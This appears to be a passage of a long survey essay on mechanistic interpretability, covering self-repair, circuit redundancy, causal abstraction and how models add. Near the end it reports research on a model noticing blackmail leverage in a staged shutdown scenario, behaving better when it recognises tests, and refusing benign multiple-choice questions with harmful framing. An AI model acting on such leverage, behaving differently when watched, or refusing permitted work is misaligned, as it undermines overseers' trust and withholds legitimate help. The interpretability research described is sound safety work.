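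The fit is weaker for more natural text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text influenced by a hidden variable with eight states. At the best layer, R² was 0.49 and a probe identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. Nobody knows the full list of hidden states for real language, but Shai and colleagues expect them to far outnumber the residual stream's dimensions, in which case a transformer would have to compress its beliefs.

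A network can compress belief states by representing separate beliefs about separate things. A joint belief about two agents with three possible states each needs nine probabilities, but two independent beliefs need only three each. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports such factored representations in transformers that model interacting agents. The factors resemble constituents more than a single point in a triangle does, because one could change while the other stays the same. However, they still don't record relations such as who loves whom.

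The theory of belief states is also compatible with classicism. Shai and colleagues note that even strings of matched brackets, which programmers usually handle with a stack, can come from a process with infinitely many hidden states. An ideal predictor must distinguish those states, but it could do so with a separate point for each or with a structured record of the open brackets. The two designs might predict familiar strings identically but differ on new ones. According to *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), the theory does not predict how a network will generalise to sequences left out of its training.

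## Does a network's ability to repair itself count against circuits?

Ablating an important part of a language model often does surprisingly little harm to its performance, because later parts change their output in ways that make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It makes ablations harder to interpret, and it might mean that networks don't perform tasks with discrete parts.

### A circuit for choosing a name

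*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described what has become a standard example of a circuit. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should predict "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 such sentences, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. One simple method works for all of them: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

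The researchers used path patching to work backwards from the output. They ran the model on the original sentence, but along one route, such as from a head directly to the output, they substituted what the head had produced on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the right name's lead over the wrong one (the margin) fell sharply, the head mattered along that route. They first found the heads that affected the output directly, then the heads that affected those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

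| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier word |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Induction heads | Use that information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Pass on the signal, which steers the name movers away from "John" |
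| Name movers | Read "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | Read "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | Raise the score of "Mary", mainly after researchers remove the name movers |

To test the circuit, they ablated every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over sentences that had the same form but three different names. This removes information about which names occurred and keeps what the sentences have in common. The circuit alone preserved 87% of the model's margin.

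When the researchers removed all three name movers from the model, however, the margin fell by only 5%. They found eight other heads that had taken over their function. Four closely resembled the name movers, but others behaved differently in the intact model, including two that read both names equally. The researchers guessed that the model had developed these backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards it for working without them.

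### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a much larger model and named it after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. They gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", to a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. For each layer, they compared its direct and total effects on the score of the most likely next token. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that score with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

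For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation should also disrupt the layers that depend on the missing output. But later layers compensated. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less after an ablation. When a middle layer was ablated, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Self-repair doesn't depend on dropout, because Chinchilla was trained without it.

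Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads in several families of models, on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{score} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing that contribution lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

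Part of this self-repair comes from layer normalisation, in which the model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger than before. If the length falls from 10 to 9.8, a score of 15 rises by about 0.3, which is enough to hide the loss of a minor head. Rushing and Nanda attributed around 30% of the repair to normalisation, but they considered this figure rough because the fractions are hard to measure.

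Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that oppose earlier components. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often produce much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the most important of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined, though which neuron was most important varied with the prompt. The amount of self-repair also varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism would explain all this.

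### Spare parts or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a single mechanism, and that "repair" is the wrong word for it. They studied four models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply removing these neurons' signal, the researchers changed it by degrees and measured how much other components contributed to the right answer. For most components, the contribution followed a straight line:

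$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in an ordinary run, 0 when the neurons carry no information about the answer, and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite answer. The slope $\gamma$ measures how the component responds.

Suppose a component contributes 1 on its own and has a slope of −2. It contributes −1 in an ordinary run, 0 when the signal is at half strength, and 1 when the signal is gone. The component was already opposing the signal before the ablation removed it. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Someone who compared only the ordinary run with the fully ablated one would mistake it for a dormant backup that had switched on.

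Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the components' contributions at two other strengths fairly well. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test fitted the pattern, all as counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the true-or-false task. This doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's figure, because they used ordinary text and a different measure.

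Components also oppose one another without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of the previous layer's output. The cancellation was absent at the start of training, and it grew when the researchers made the earlier layer's output stronger. This fits the idea of counterweights, but it can't account for all self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads and doesn't show this pattern.

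*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for real backups. The researchers removed the three name movers, then looked for heads whose removal now mattered more. This method picked out the eight known backups well, even with normalisation held fixed. With the name movers gone, the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. It fell by a further 0.57 when the researchers forced the backups to keep producing their ordinary output.

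Gong and colleagues call these heads dormant, but their contribution of 0.57 isn't zero, and it grew gradually as the researchers removed more name movers. Both observations fit Ahmad and colleagues' account. The two teams disagree mainly about what to call the response. Particular heads produce the response, and preventing it makes the model worse at the task.

### Does each task have one circuit?

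If several sets of components can do the same job, a search for "the" circuit may find any of them. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 repeatedly for circuits that perform the indirect-object task, penalising connections that an earlier search had already used. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96. Each scored the right name above the wrong one every time when all other connections were removed. Across 20 circuits, accuracy averaged 99.6%, and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no unique mechanism and that, unlike backups, the alternatives are active in normal operation.

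These circuits aren't independent copies, though. With the first circuit removed, the rest of the network was right only 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Yet it still contained over 90% of the second circuit's connections. Either the second circuit needs the connections it shares with the first, or the other remaining parts of the network interfere with it.

A circuit's success at a task in isolation is also weak evidence of how the whole network performs it. Chen and colleagues found a path of only three connections that was right 86.7% of the time on its own, running through a head that Wang and colleagues had classified as a negative name mover. The path leaves out the inputs that normally control where this head reads, so the head probably lowers the scores of all the names, and lowers John's most because "John" appears twice. That would put Mary ahead, but the intact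 model relies on heads that raise Mary's score.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a less radical explanation of why circuits differ. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. Even two searches with tokens of the same frequency found different connections. The average overlap fell with model size, from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest, where 1 means the circuits are identical.

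But connections found with only one kind of token helped almost as much with the other kinds. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests correctly detected two mechanisms. The variation in the connections found for the copying task therefore seems to come mostly from the search.

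How consistent and task-specific a circuit appears also depends on the components it is built from. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits across six tasks and five models. In circuits built from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, typically 89% of the circuit for one prompt also appeared in the circuits for at least half of the other prompts. In circuits built from individual neurons, the figure was 4%. But with the larger components, ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own, while neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. A readable neuron can therefore help a model answer one prompt and play no part in answering the next prompt of the same kind.

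Two common search methods also found different circuits for the same task, with an average overlap of 0.23. The circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

Some disagreements arise because researchers are asking different questions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing outputs with zeros removes all the information they carry, so the indirect-object circuit has to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. Replacing outputs with their average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Other differences are harder to justify. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits changed when researchers only drew a new sample of prompts, and changed more in larger models.

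Comparisons between models are more encouraging if we look only at the general roles that heads play. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found name movers and S-inhibition heads in Pythia models of several sizes, though one model's circuit had no duplicate token heads. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of a model trained from different starting weights. Heads in the middle layers varied most between copies, while the residual stream was fairly stable.

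Size may not be the main factor. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) studied six models and found that circuits were concentrated in one or two heads in the models that use grouped-query attention, a design in which heads share some of their calculations. In models of similar size with ordinary attention, the circuits were spread out and hard to disable.

### The argument from redundancy

Together, self-repair and unstable circuits suggest an argument against discrete parts:

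1. If a network performed a task with discrete parts, removing those parts would stop it from performing the task.
2. Researchers can remove the parts that seem responsible, and the network still performs the task.
3. Different searches find different circuits for one task, and nothing makes any of them the real one.
4. So the network has no discrete parts for the task, and the ability belongs to the network as a whole.

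The first premise is false for systems with spare parts. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine and a person can live with one kidney, but engines and kidneys are still discrete parts. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, each able to produce the answer alone. Removing one wouldn't change the answer, but a complete explanation has to include both. Biologists use the term "degeneracy" for cases where parts with different structures can do the same job, and Bayat Makou and colleagues compare their circuits to these cases.

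This reply could become an excuse, since one can blame any failed ablation on a backup that nobody has found. In GPT-2 Small, however, researchers have identified the backups. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

The second premise relies on ablations, which can put a network into states that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but the effect of normalisation made them suspect that many cases of self-repair are side effects of the experiment. A model never loses a head in normal use, so it has no obvious reason to learn backups, though McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes disrupts components, which would favour having them. But defenders of circuits can't rely too heavily on this reply, because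 ablations are also their main evidence that circuits exist.

The third premise has a lot of evidence behind it, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose ten components each add 1 to the right answer's score and the model needs a total of 5. Any five components are then enough, so there are 252 equally small circuits, some of which share no components. Chen and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, in which many different selections of small contributions add up to nearly the same total. But the model in the example still has ten discrete parts, and we know exactly what each contributes, even though there is no fact about which five are the circuit.

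Which components belong to a circuit then depends partly on where researchers set the threshold. Rushing and Nanda point out that importance is usually very uneven, so the few largest contributors should stay in the circuit even if self-repair hides part of their effect. When contributions are more even, listing every component with the size of its contribution is more informative than giving the smallest set that works.

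The argument therefore doesn't show that networks lack parts, but it does count against strong claims of localisation. Finding a small circuit that performs a task doesn't show that the network uses nothing else for it, or that disabling the circuit will remove the ability. And if ablating a component doesn't harm performance, that doesn't show the component was idle.

### Redundant symbols

Classical systems can be redundant too. A spacecraft may carry three computers that run the same program and follow the majority output, so disabling one doesn't change what the spacecraft does. The computers still manipulate symbols with constituent structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore treated resistance to damage as a question of how a system is built, which classicism leaves open.

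A system can also have localised functions without being classical. Removing one node from Fodor and Pylyshyn's connectionist machine would stop it from inferring "A" from "A and B", yet the machine has no constituent structure. So whether a network survives ablation is weak evidence of whether it has symbols.

The function of the indirect-object circuit is more relevant. According to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect. The heads therefore work partly by indicating a place in the sentence, regardless of which name is there. The name movers can copy almost any name. This looks like a rule that applies to names in general, as a classical rule would.

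But the rule depends on repetition, not on who is giving and who is receiving. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead of Mary's, the model was wrong only 0.4% of the time, so the added length did not cause the errors. An extra mention of Mary would not mislead a process that responded to the grammatical roles in the last sentence.

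## When is a symbolic algorithm a true description of a network?

Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing a name seems to follow a simple algorithm that discards the repeated name and outputs the other. A different algorithm would work out who is giving and who is receiving. Both give the same answers on the usual sentences, so researchers can't tell from correct answers which one the network follows. They have to compare the network's intermediate steps with each algorithm's, and causal abstraction is one way to do so.

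### Swapping a value in both

To test whether an algorithm describes a network, researchers match each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network, then make corresponding changes to both. If the results keep agreeing, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One algorithm for this computes S = x + y and then adds z. S is 3 for the input 1, 2, 3 and 9 for the input 4, 5, 7. If we run the algorithm on the first input but replace S with its value from the second, the answer changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. Another algorithm computes T = y + z and then adds x. T is 12 for the second input, so replacing T gives 1 + 12 = 13. Researchers call the same swap in a network an interchange intervention, which is activation patching where the algorithm is used to predict the network's output.

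Suppose the network has two hidden neurons. The first computes 0.6S + 0.8z and the second computes 0.8S − 0.6z. The output is 1.4 times the first plus 0.2 times the second, which always equals S + z.

| Copied from the run on 4, 5, 7 into the run on 1, 2, 3 | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 | 0.6 | 6 |
| The first neuron | 11 | 0.6 | 15.52 |
| The second neuron | 4.2 | 3 | 6.48 |
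| The value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) | 7.8 | 5.4 | 12 |

The first algorithm passes because the direction encodes S, although neither neuron does. The rival fails because the hidden layer encodes only x + y and z, and y + z cannot be computed from those.

A network can represent a symbolic variable in a non-symbolic form. In the algorithm, S is an ordinary variable that a programmer could store as a numeral, but the network represents it as a graded direction that uses both neurons.

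Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a trained network with this property. It was trained to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists give this task to children and chimpanzees, and some have argued that it requires a symbolic architecture. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. In earlier work, Geiger and others found no groups of neurons that carried the two intermediate results, but when they rotated the axes of a hidden layer, they found directions that did.

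Large networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner treat 100% as exact abstraction and anything lower as approximate. They prefer such interventions to probes, which test only whether a state carries information. On the account of representation they adopt, the system must also use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent.

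### One small network, thousands of explanations

An interchange intervention can rule out a wrong algorithm, as it did with T, but several algorithms may pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that the two are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to list every circuit.

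A search that started from the network found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently labeled as logic gates in 536 ways. A second search started from algorithms and tried only two. Both could be mapped onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 ways in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

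The circuit counts are the weaker part of this result, because a circuit that works alone need not be what the whole network uses. Méloux and colleagues also count one algorithm in two places as two explanations, so redundancy alone could raise the count. The finding that two different algorithms passed the causal test is harder to dismiss. However, XOR has only four input combinations, so few swaps could tell the algorithms apart. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

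Choosing the simplest explanation is a natural response, but in the XOR experiments it did not narrow the choice to one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* treats interpretation as a trade-off between faithfulness and complexity, and proves a criterion under which compressing a model's description yields more concise explanations.

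### When the map does the work

The adding network needed only a rotation to reveal S, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map between activation vectors and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. They make four further assumptions:

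- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every input produces its own activation vector in every layer.
- Every layer has some vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The theorem holds because the map itself can compute the algorithm's variable. If every input has its own vector, a powerful enough map can recover the input from the vector and calculate the variable's value. After a swap, it can produce a vector that makes the later layers give the predicted answer. The theorem doesn't apply to the adding network, which breaks the second assumption. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 produce the same hidden vector, so no map could recover y + z from it. Language models seem to lose much less information about their inputs.

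Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a version of the indirect-object task. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the two names recurred in the same order or in reverse. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. With a linear map, interchange intervention accuracy on the largest model rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did.

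The method therefore needs to assume linearity. A rotation can select directions but can compute little of the algorithm itself, so a successful swap is evidence about the network. But researchers who allow only rotations assume that the network stores the variable linearly, so the test can't confirm that it does. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to read their results as support for linear representations, but admitted that they could not justify this formally.

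Even under this restriction, a rotation can isolate a group of dimensions as well as a single one, so it could find the six dimensions that hold Claude's curve for character counts. It would miss the code in the small recurrent networks that stored a token's position by magnitude, because the tokens in those networks share all their dimensions.

### Testing the map on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to program states counts as implementation, almost anything implements almost any program. Many philosophers replied that the mapping must also respect cause and effect. The theorem shows that this requirement is still too weak if the mapping is otherwise unrestricted.

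Suppose a small circuit for the task with two pairs computes whether the first pair matches, and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but we can define that variable from the other two, because the second pair matches exactly when the result for the first pair equals the final answer. Under the permissive definition, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm that checks each pair in turn. But to change the result for the first pair while leaving the second alone, a researcher has to replace the rule the circuit uses to compute its final answer, rather than just set a value.

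Geiger and colleagues don't reject the permissive definition, since even a contrived map shows researchers how to control the network. They think it is hard to ask for more when the set of inputs is fixed. But people usually want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do with new inputs. For example, a child who uses the obvious algorithm to compare two shapes and then two faces should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A map that ignores how the system works gives no reason to trust such predictions. Geiger and colleagues suggest that linear maps may be preferable because such maps are more likely to pick out carriers that the system uses.

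Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. When they trained a non-linear map on some names and tested it on others, accuracy was low. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira. So researchers can test a map on new inputs instead of assuming it is good. Whether an algorithm is a true description then depends on the range of inputs, since one that describes a network well on one range may fail outside it.

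Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out which conclusions each kind of experiment justifies. If activations in some layer predict that a model will refuse a request, researchers may conclude that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they may conclude that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will persist under new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A claim about what would have happened in a particular conversation needs even stronger evidence.

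On this view, experiments identify a class of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. The available tests can't tell apart the two algorithms for XOR. The same was true of the two algorithms for choosing a name until Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated Mary's name.

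### How do language models add?

Addition is a good test case because people know several algorithms for it, and researchers have proposed three accounts of how language models add.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent each number on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add, the models combine the positions of the two numbers as if turning a clock hand. On the circle of 10, for example, 36 is at 216 degrees and 47 is at 252. These angles add up to 468 degrees, which is one full turn plus 108 degrees, the position of 3. On the circle of 100, the angles add up to the position of 83. The line can distinguish 83 from 183, which has the same position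 on every circle.

In GPT-J, the model they examined most closely, a few attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The helix takes only nine numbers to specify, but substituting it for a number's real vector worked nearly as well as substituting the whole vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Their map is therefore much less flexible than the ones that fitted random networks. The helix did less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it may not fully describe how these models represent numbers.

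This is better evidence for how the model represents the answer than for how it computes the answer. A model that looked up 83 in a table could still represent it on a helix, because that is how it represents numbers. The inputs to individual neurons in GPT-J also follow the helices, which makes a lookup table less likely.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about four models, including GPT-J. They found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for most of the models' arithmetic. Each neuron seemed to follow a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons raise the scores of other sets of numbers, and 158 ends up with the highest total score. The researchers matched 91%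 of the most important neurons to such rules, counting a neuron as a match if its strongest responses overlapped enough with the rule's predictions. They call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics" and say it is neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

In the third account, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, the other computes its last digit, 5, from 6 and 9, and together they give 95.

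The three accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be detecting a position on the line, and one that responds to even numbers could be detecting a position on the circle of 2. The rough path could rely on the line and the largest circle, and the exact path on the circle of 10. A clock at the level of whole layers could then consist of many heuristics in individual neurons. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as one part of a more complicated mechanism.

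The two accounts differ on whether a single rule covers all the cases. A clock treats every pair of numbers alike, whereas a collection of heuristics can fail on some pairs. GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right, and an exact clock would get them all. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments used only sums the model got right, so they can't show whether a slightly faulty clock would explain the errors. Writing both accounts as algorithms would let researchers test which better predicts the wrong answers.

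None of the three is the method taught in school of lining up digits and carrying. The models in the first two studies received each number as a single token, so their input did not contain separate digits. Longer numbers, which models receive as several tokens, would better test whether models process a numeral through its parts.

### Implementing, approximating and describing

A network implements an algorithm in the strict sense if the two agree under every relevant swap, using a map that also works on new inputs. The invented adding network does this, but a trained network may do so only at some stages of training. Millière and Buckner describe the small transformer that learned modular addition in stages. It first memorised answers, then gradually built a general method, and finally lost the memorised answers. In the middle of training, neither memorisation nor the general method alone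 would have fully described how it worked.

Smolensky argued in 1988 that symbolic rules only approximate what a network does, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. This reasonably describes addition in GPT-J. It also gives a meaning to interchange intervention accuracy below 100%, though the figure can mislead because where the errors occur matters more than how many there are. A network might follow an algorithm with some noise, or it might follow a different algorithm that usually agrees. For example, an algorithm based on who gives and who receives would predict GPT-2's choice of name on over 99% of the usual sentences but would still be the wrong algorithm.

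A symbolic description can also be useful without describing a network's internal steps. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, rely on David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the hardware that runs the procedure. Aerodynamics, for instance, explains why birds can fly, and feathers and muscles explain how. Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbol systems such as grammar and logic describe the problems that people and language models solve, while processes more like those of neural networks approximate the solutions. They point out that language models learn from text, code and mathematics, all products of symbol systems. World knowledge also distorts both people's and language models' judgements of whether an argument is valid.

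This is a plausible account of why networks often look symbolic from outside, but it can't establish what happens inside them. Arithmetic is the right description of the problem whether a model uses a clock algorithm, heuristics or a table of answers. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether networks solve such problems by implementing symbol systems, and think interpretability research will help answer that question.

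A network could strictly implement a symbolic algorithm without being classical. S has a stable meaning, like a temperature stored in a thermostat, but neither is part of a larger symbol. A test for classical structure needs an algorithm that contains structured representations, with the subject and object of "John loves Mary" as separate variables. Replacing the subject should then leave the object unchanged, as it did in some of the binding experiments.

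The tokening condition also gives classicists their own reason to restrict the map. In the circuit that never checks the second pair, changing the algorithm's variable for the first pair means replacing a rule. Geiger and colleagues conclude that this variable's carrier can't simply be a set of the circuit's states, and instead identify it with an operation a researcher could perform on the circuit. An operation is not a physical part of a representation, so a variable carried this way would fail the tokening condition.

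## What can interpretability achieve if representations are not symbol-like?

Interpretability researchers have different goals, and some goals require finding more structure in a network than others. Some researchers hope to show that a model is safe by listing all its features and finding nothing dangerous among them. Others want to show that a model has a particular worrying representation, to predict or change its behavior, or to explain a single incident, such as the model reporting a false result.

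Only the safety catalogue needs a complete set of readable atoms, because its purpose is to show that a model has no dangerous ones. Finding one dangerous atom is enough to reject a model, but ruling them out requires checking every atom. Each atom also needs a single recognisable meaning. If a latent labelled "cooking" were also active on recipes for poison, an inspector relying on the label would miss the danger.

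Researchers can show that a worrying representation exists by finding it once, whether it is a direction, a stretch of a curve or a pattern across many neurons. If they don't find it, they learn little about whether it exists. Predicting behaviour requires an internal signal that reliably accompanies it, and changing behaviour requires an edit with a reliable effect. To explain a single incident, researchers have to identify its causes, but the representations involved don't have to mean the same thing in other texts.

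Even a complete catalogue of a model's concepts might not show what the model is doing with them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Representations of "leverage" and "blackmail" became active as it read, but the model never threatened blackmail in the ordinary version of the test. Someone who saw only a list of the active concepts couldn't tell whether the model was planning blackmail or had merely noticed the opportunity, because the list doesn't show how the concepts are related.

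### The case against taking networks apart

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, in which vast numbers of parts affect one another weakly. Meteorologists forecast rain without tracking individual molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they suggest, the model could have been far smaller. An explanation short enough to understand must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to omit the rare cases in which AI systems are most likely to be dangerous.

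They also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla used for one task, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

The compression argument is a good one against the safety catalogue, but it has little to do with symbols, since a classical program with terabytes of rules would be just as hard to summarise. The argument is weaker against the other aims. An explanation of one wrong answer has to cover only one run of the model, and some networks have short explanations. For example, describing the method that a small transformer learned for modular addition takes far less space than listing its weights.

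Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside networks, but they favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaningful patterns across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them. This approach does not try to explain the whole network, but it keeps much of interpretability researchers' everyday work. Their worry about rare cases applies to it too, because a pattern that researchers identify on ordinary examples may fail on unusual ones.

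Chris Potts defends the field's record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of tracing a classifier's decisions to build the best image classifier of its time. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers. These cases show that partial understanding can be useful. Researchers used this work to make AI systems more capable, but nobody used it to certify that a system was safe.

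### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is the simplest tool that works without a dictionary. To build one for harmful requests, researchers collect activation vectors from harmful and harmless requests, then adjust a direction $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ until this formula separates them:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so $p$ can be the estimated probability that the request is harmful. The probe can work even if the rest of the vector is unreadable, and $\mathbf{w}$ doesn't have to be one of the network's own units. The values don't have to lie on a straight line either, since a probe could read Claude's character count from a curve. But researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, so they will find only the properties they thought to look for.

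Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected probes built from a few SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes do. This was mostly false, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues on that team published in December 2025. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a steering vector to its activations, or subtracting it. They often make the vector by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another, such as prompts that mention a test and matched prompts that don't. Nanda and colleagues describe how Anthropic used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in safety tests had dropped to 0%. The model had also become better at recognising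 tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The edit may have disturbed the model in other ways, so 8% is not a precise estimate of how it would behave outside a test, but the increase showed that the original score couldn't be trusted.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on a set of multiple-choice questions. The model's accuracy was 100%, but it fell to 48.1% when the questions had a harmful framing. Steering a single learned feature connected with refusal raised it to 93%. The researchers did rely on a readable unit here, but they needed only one.

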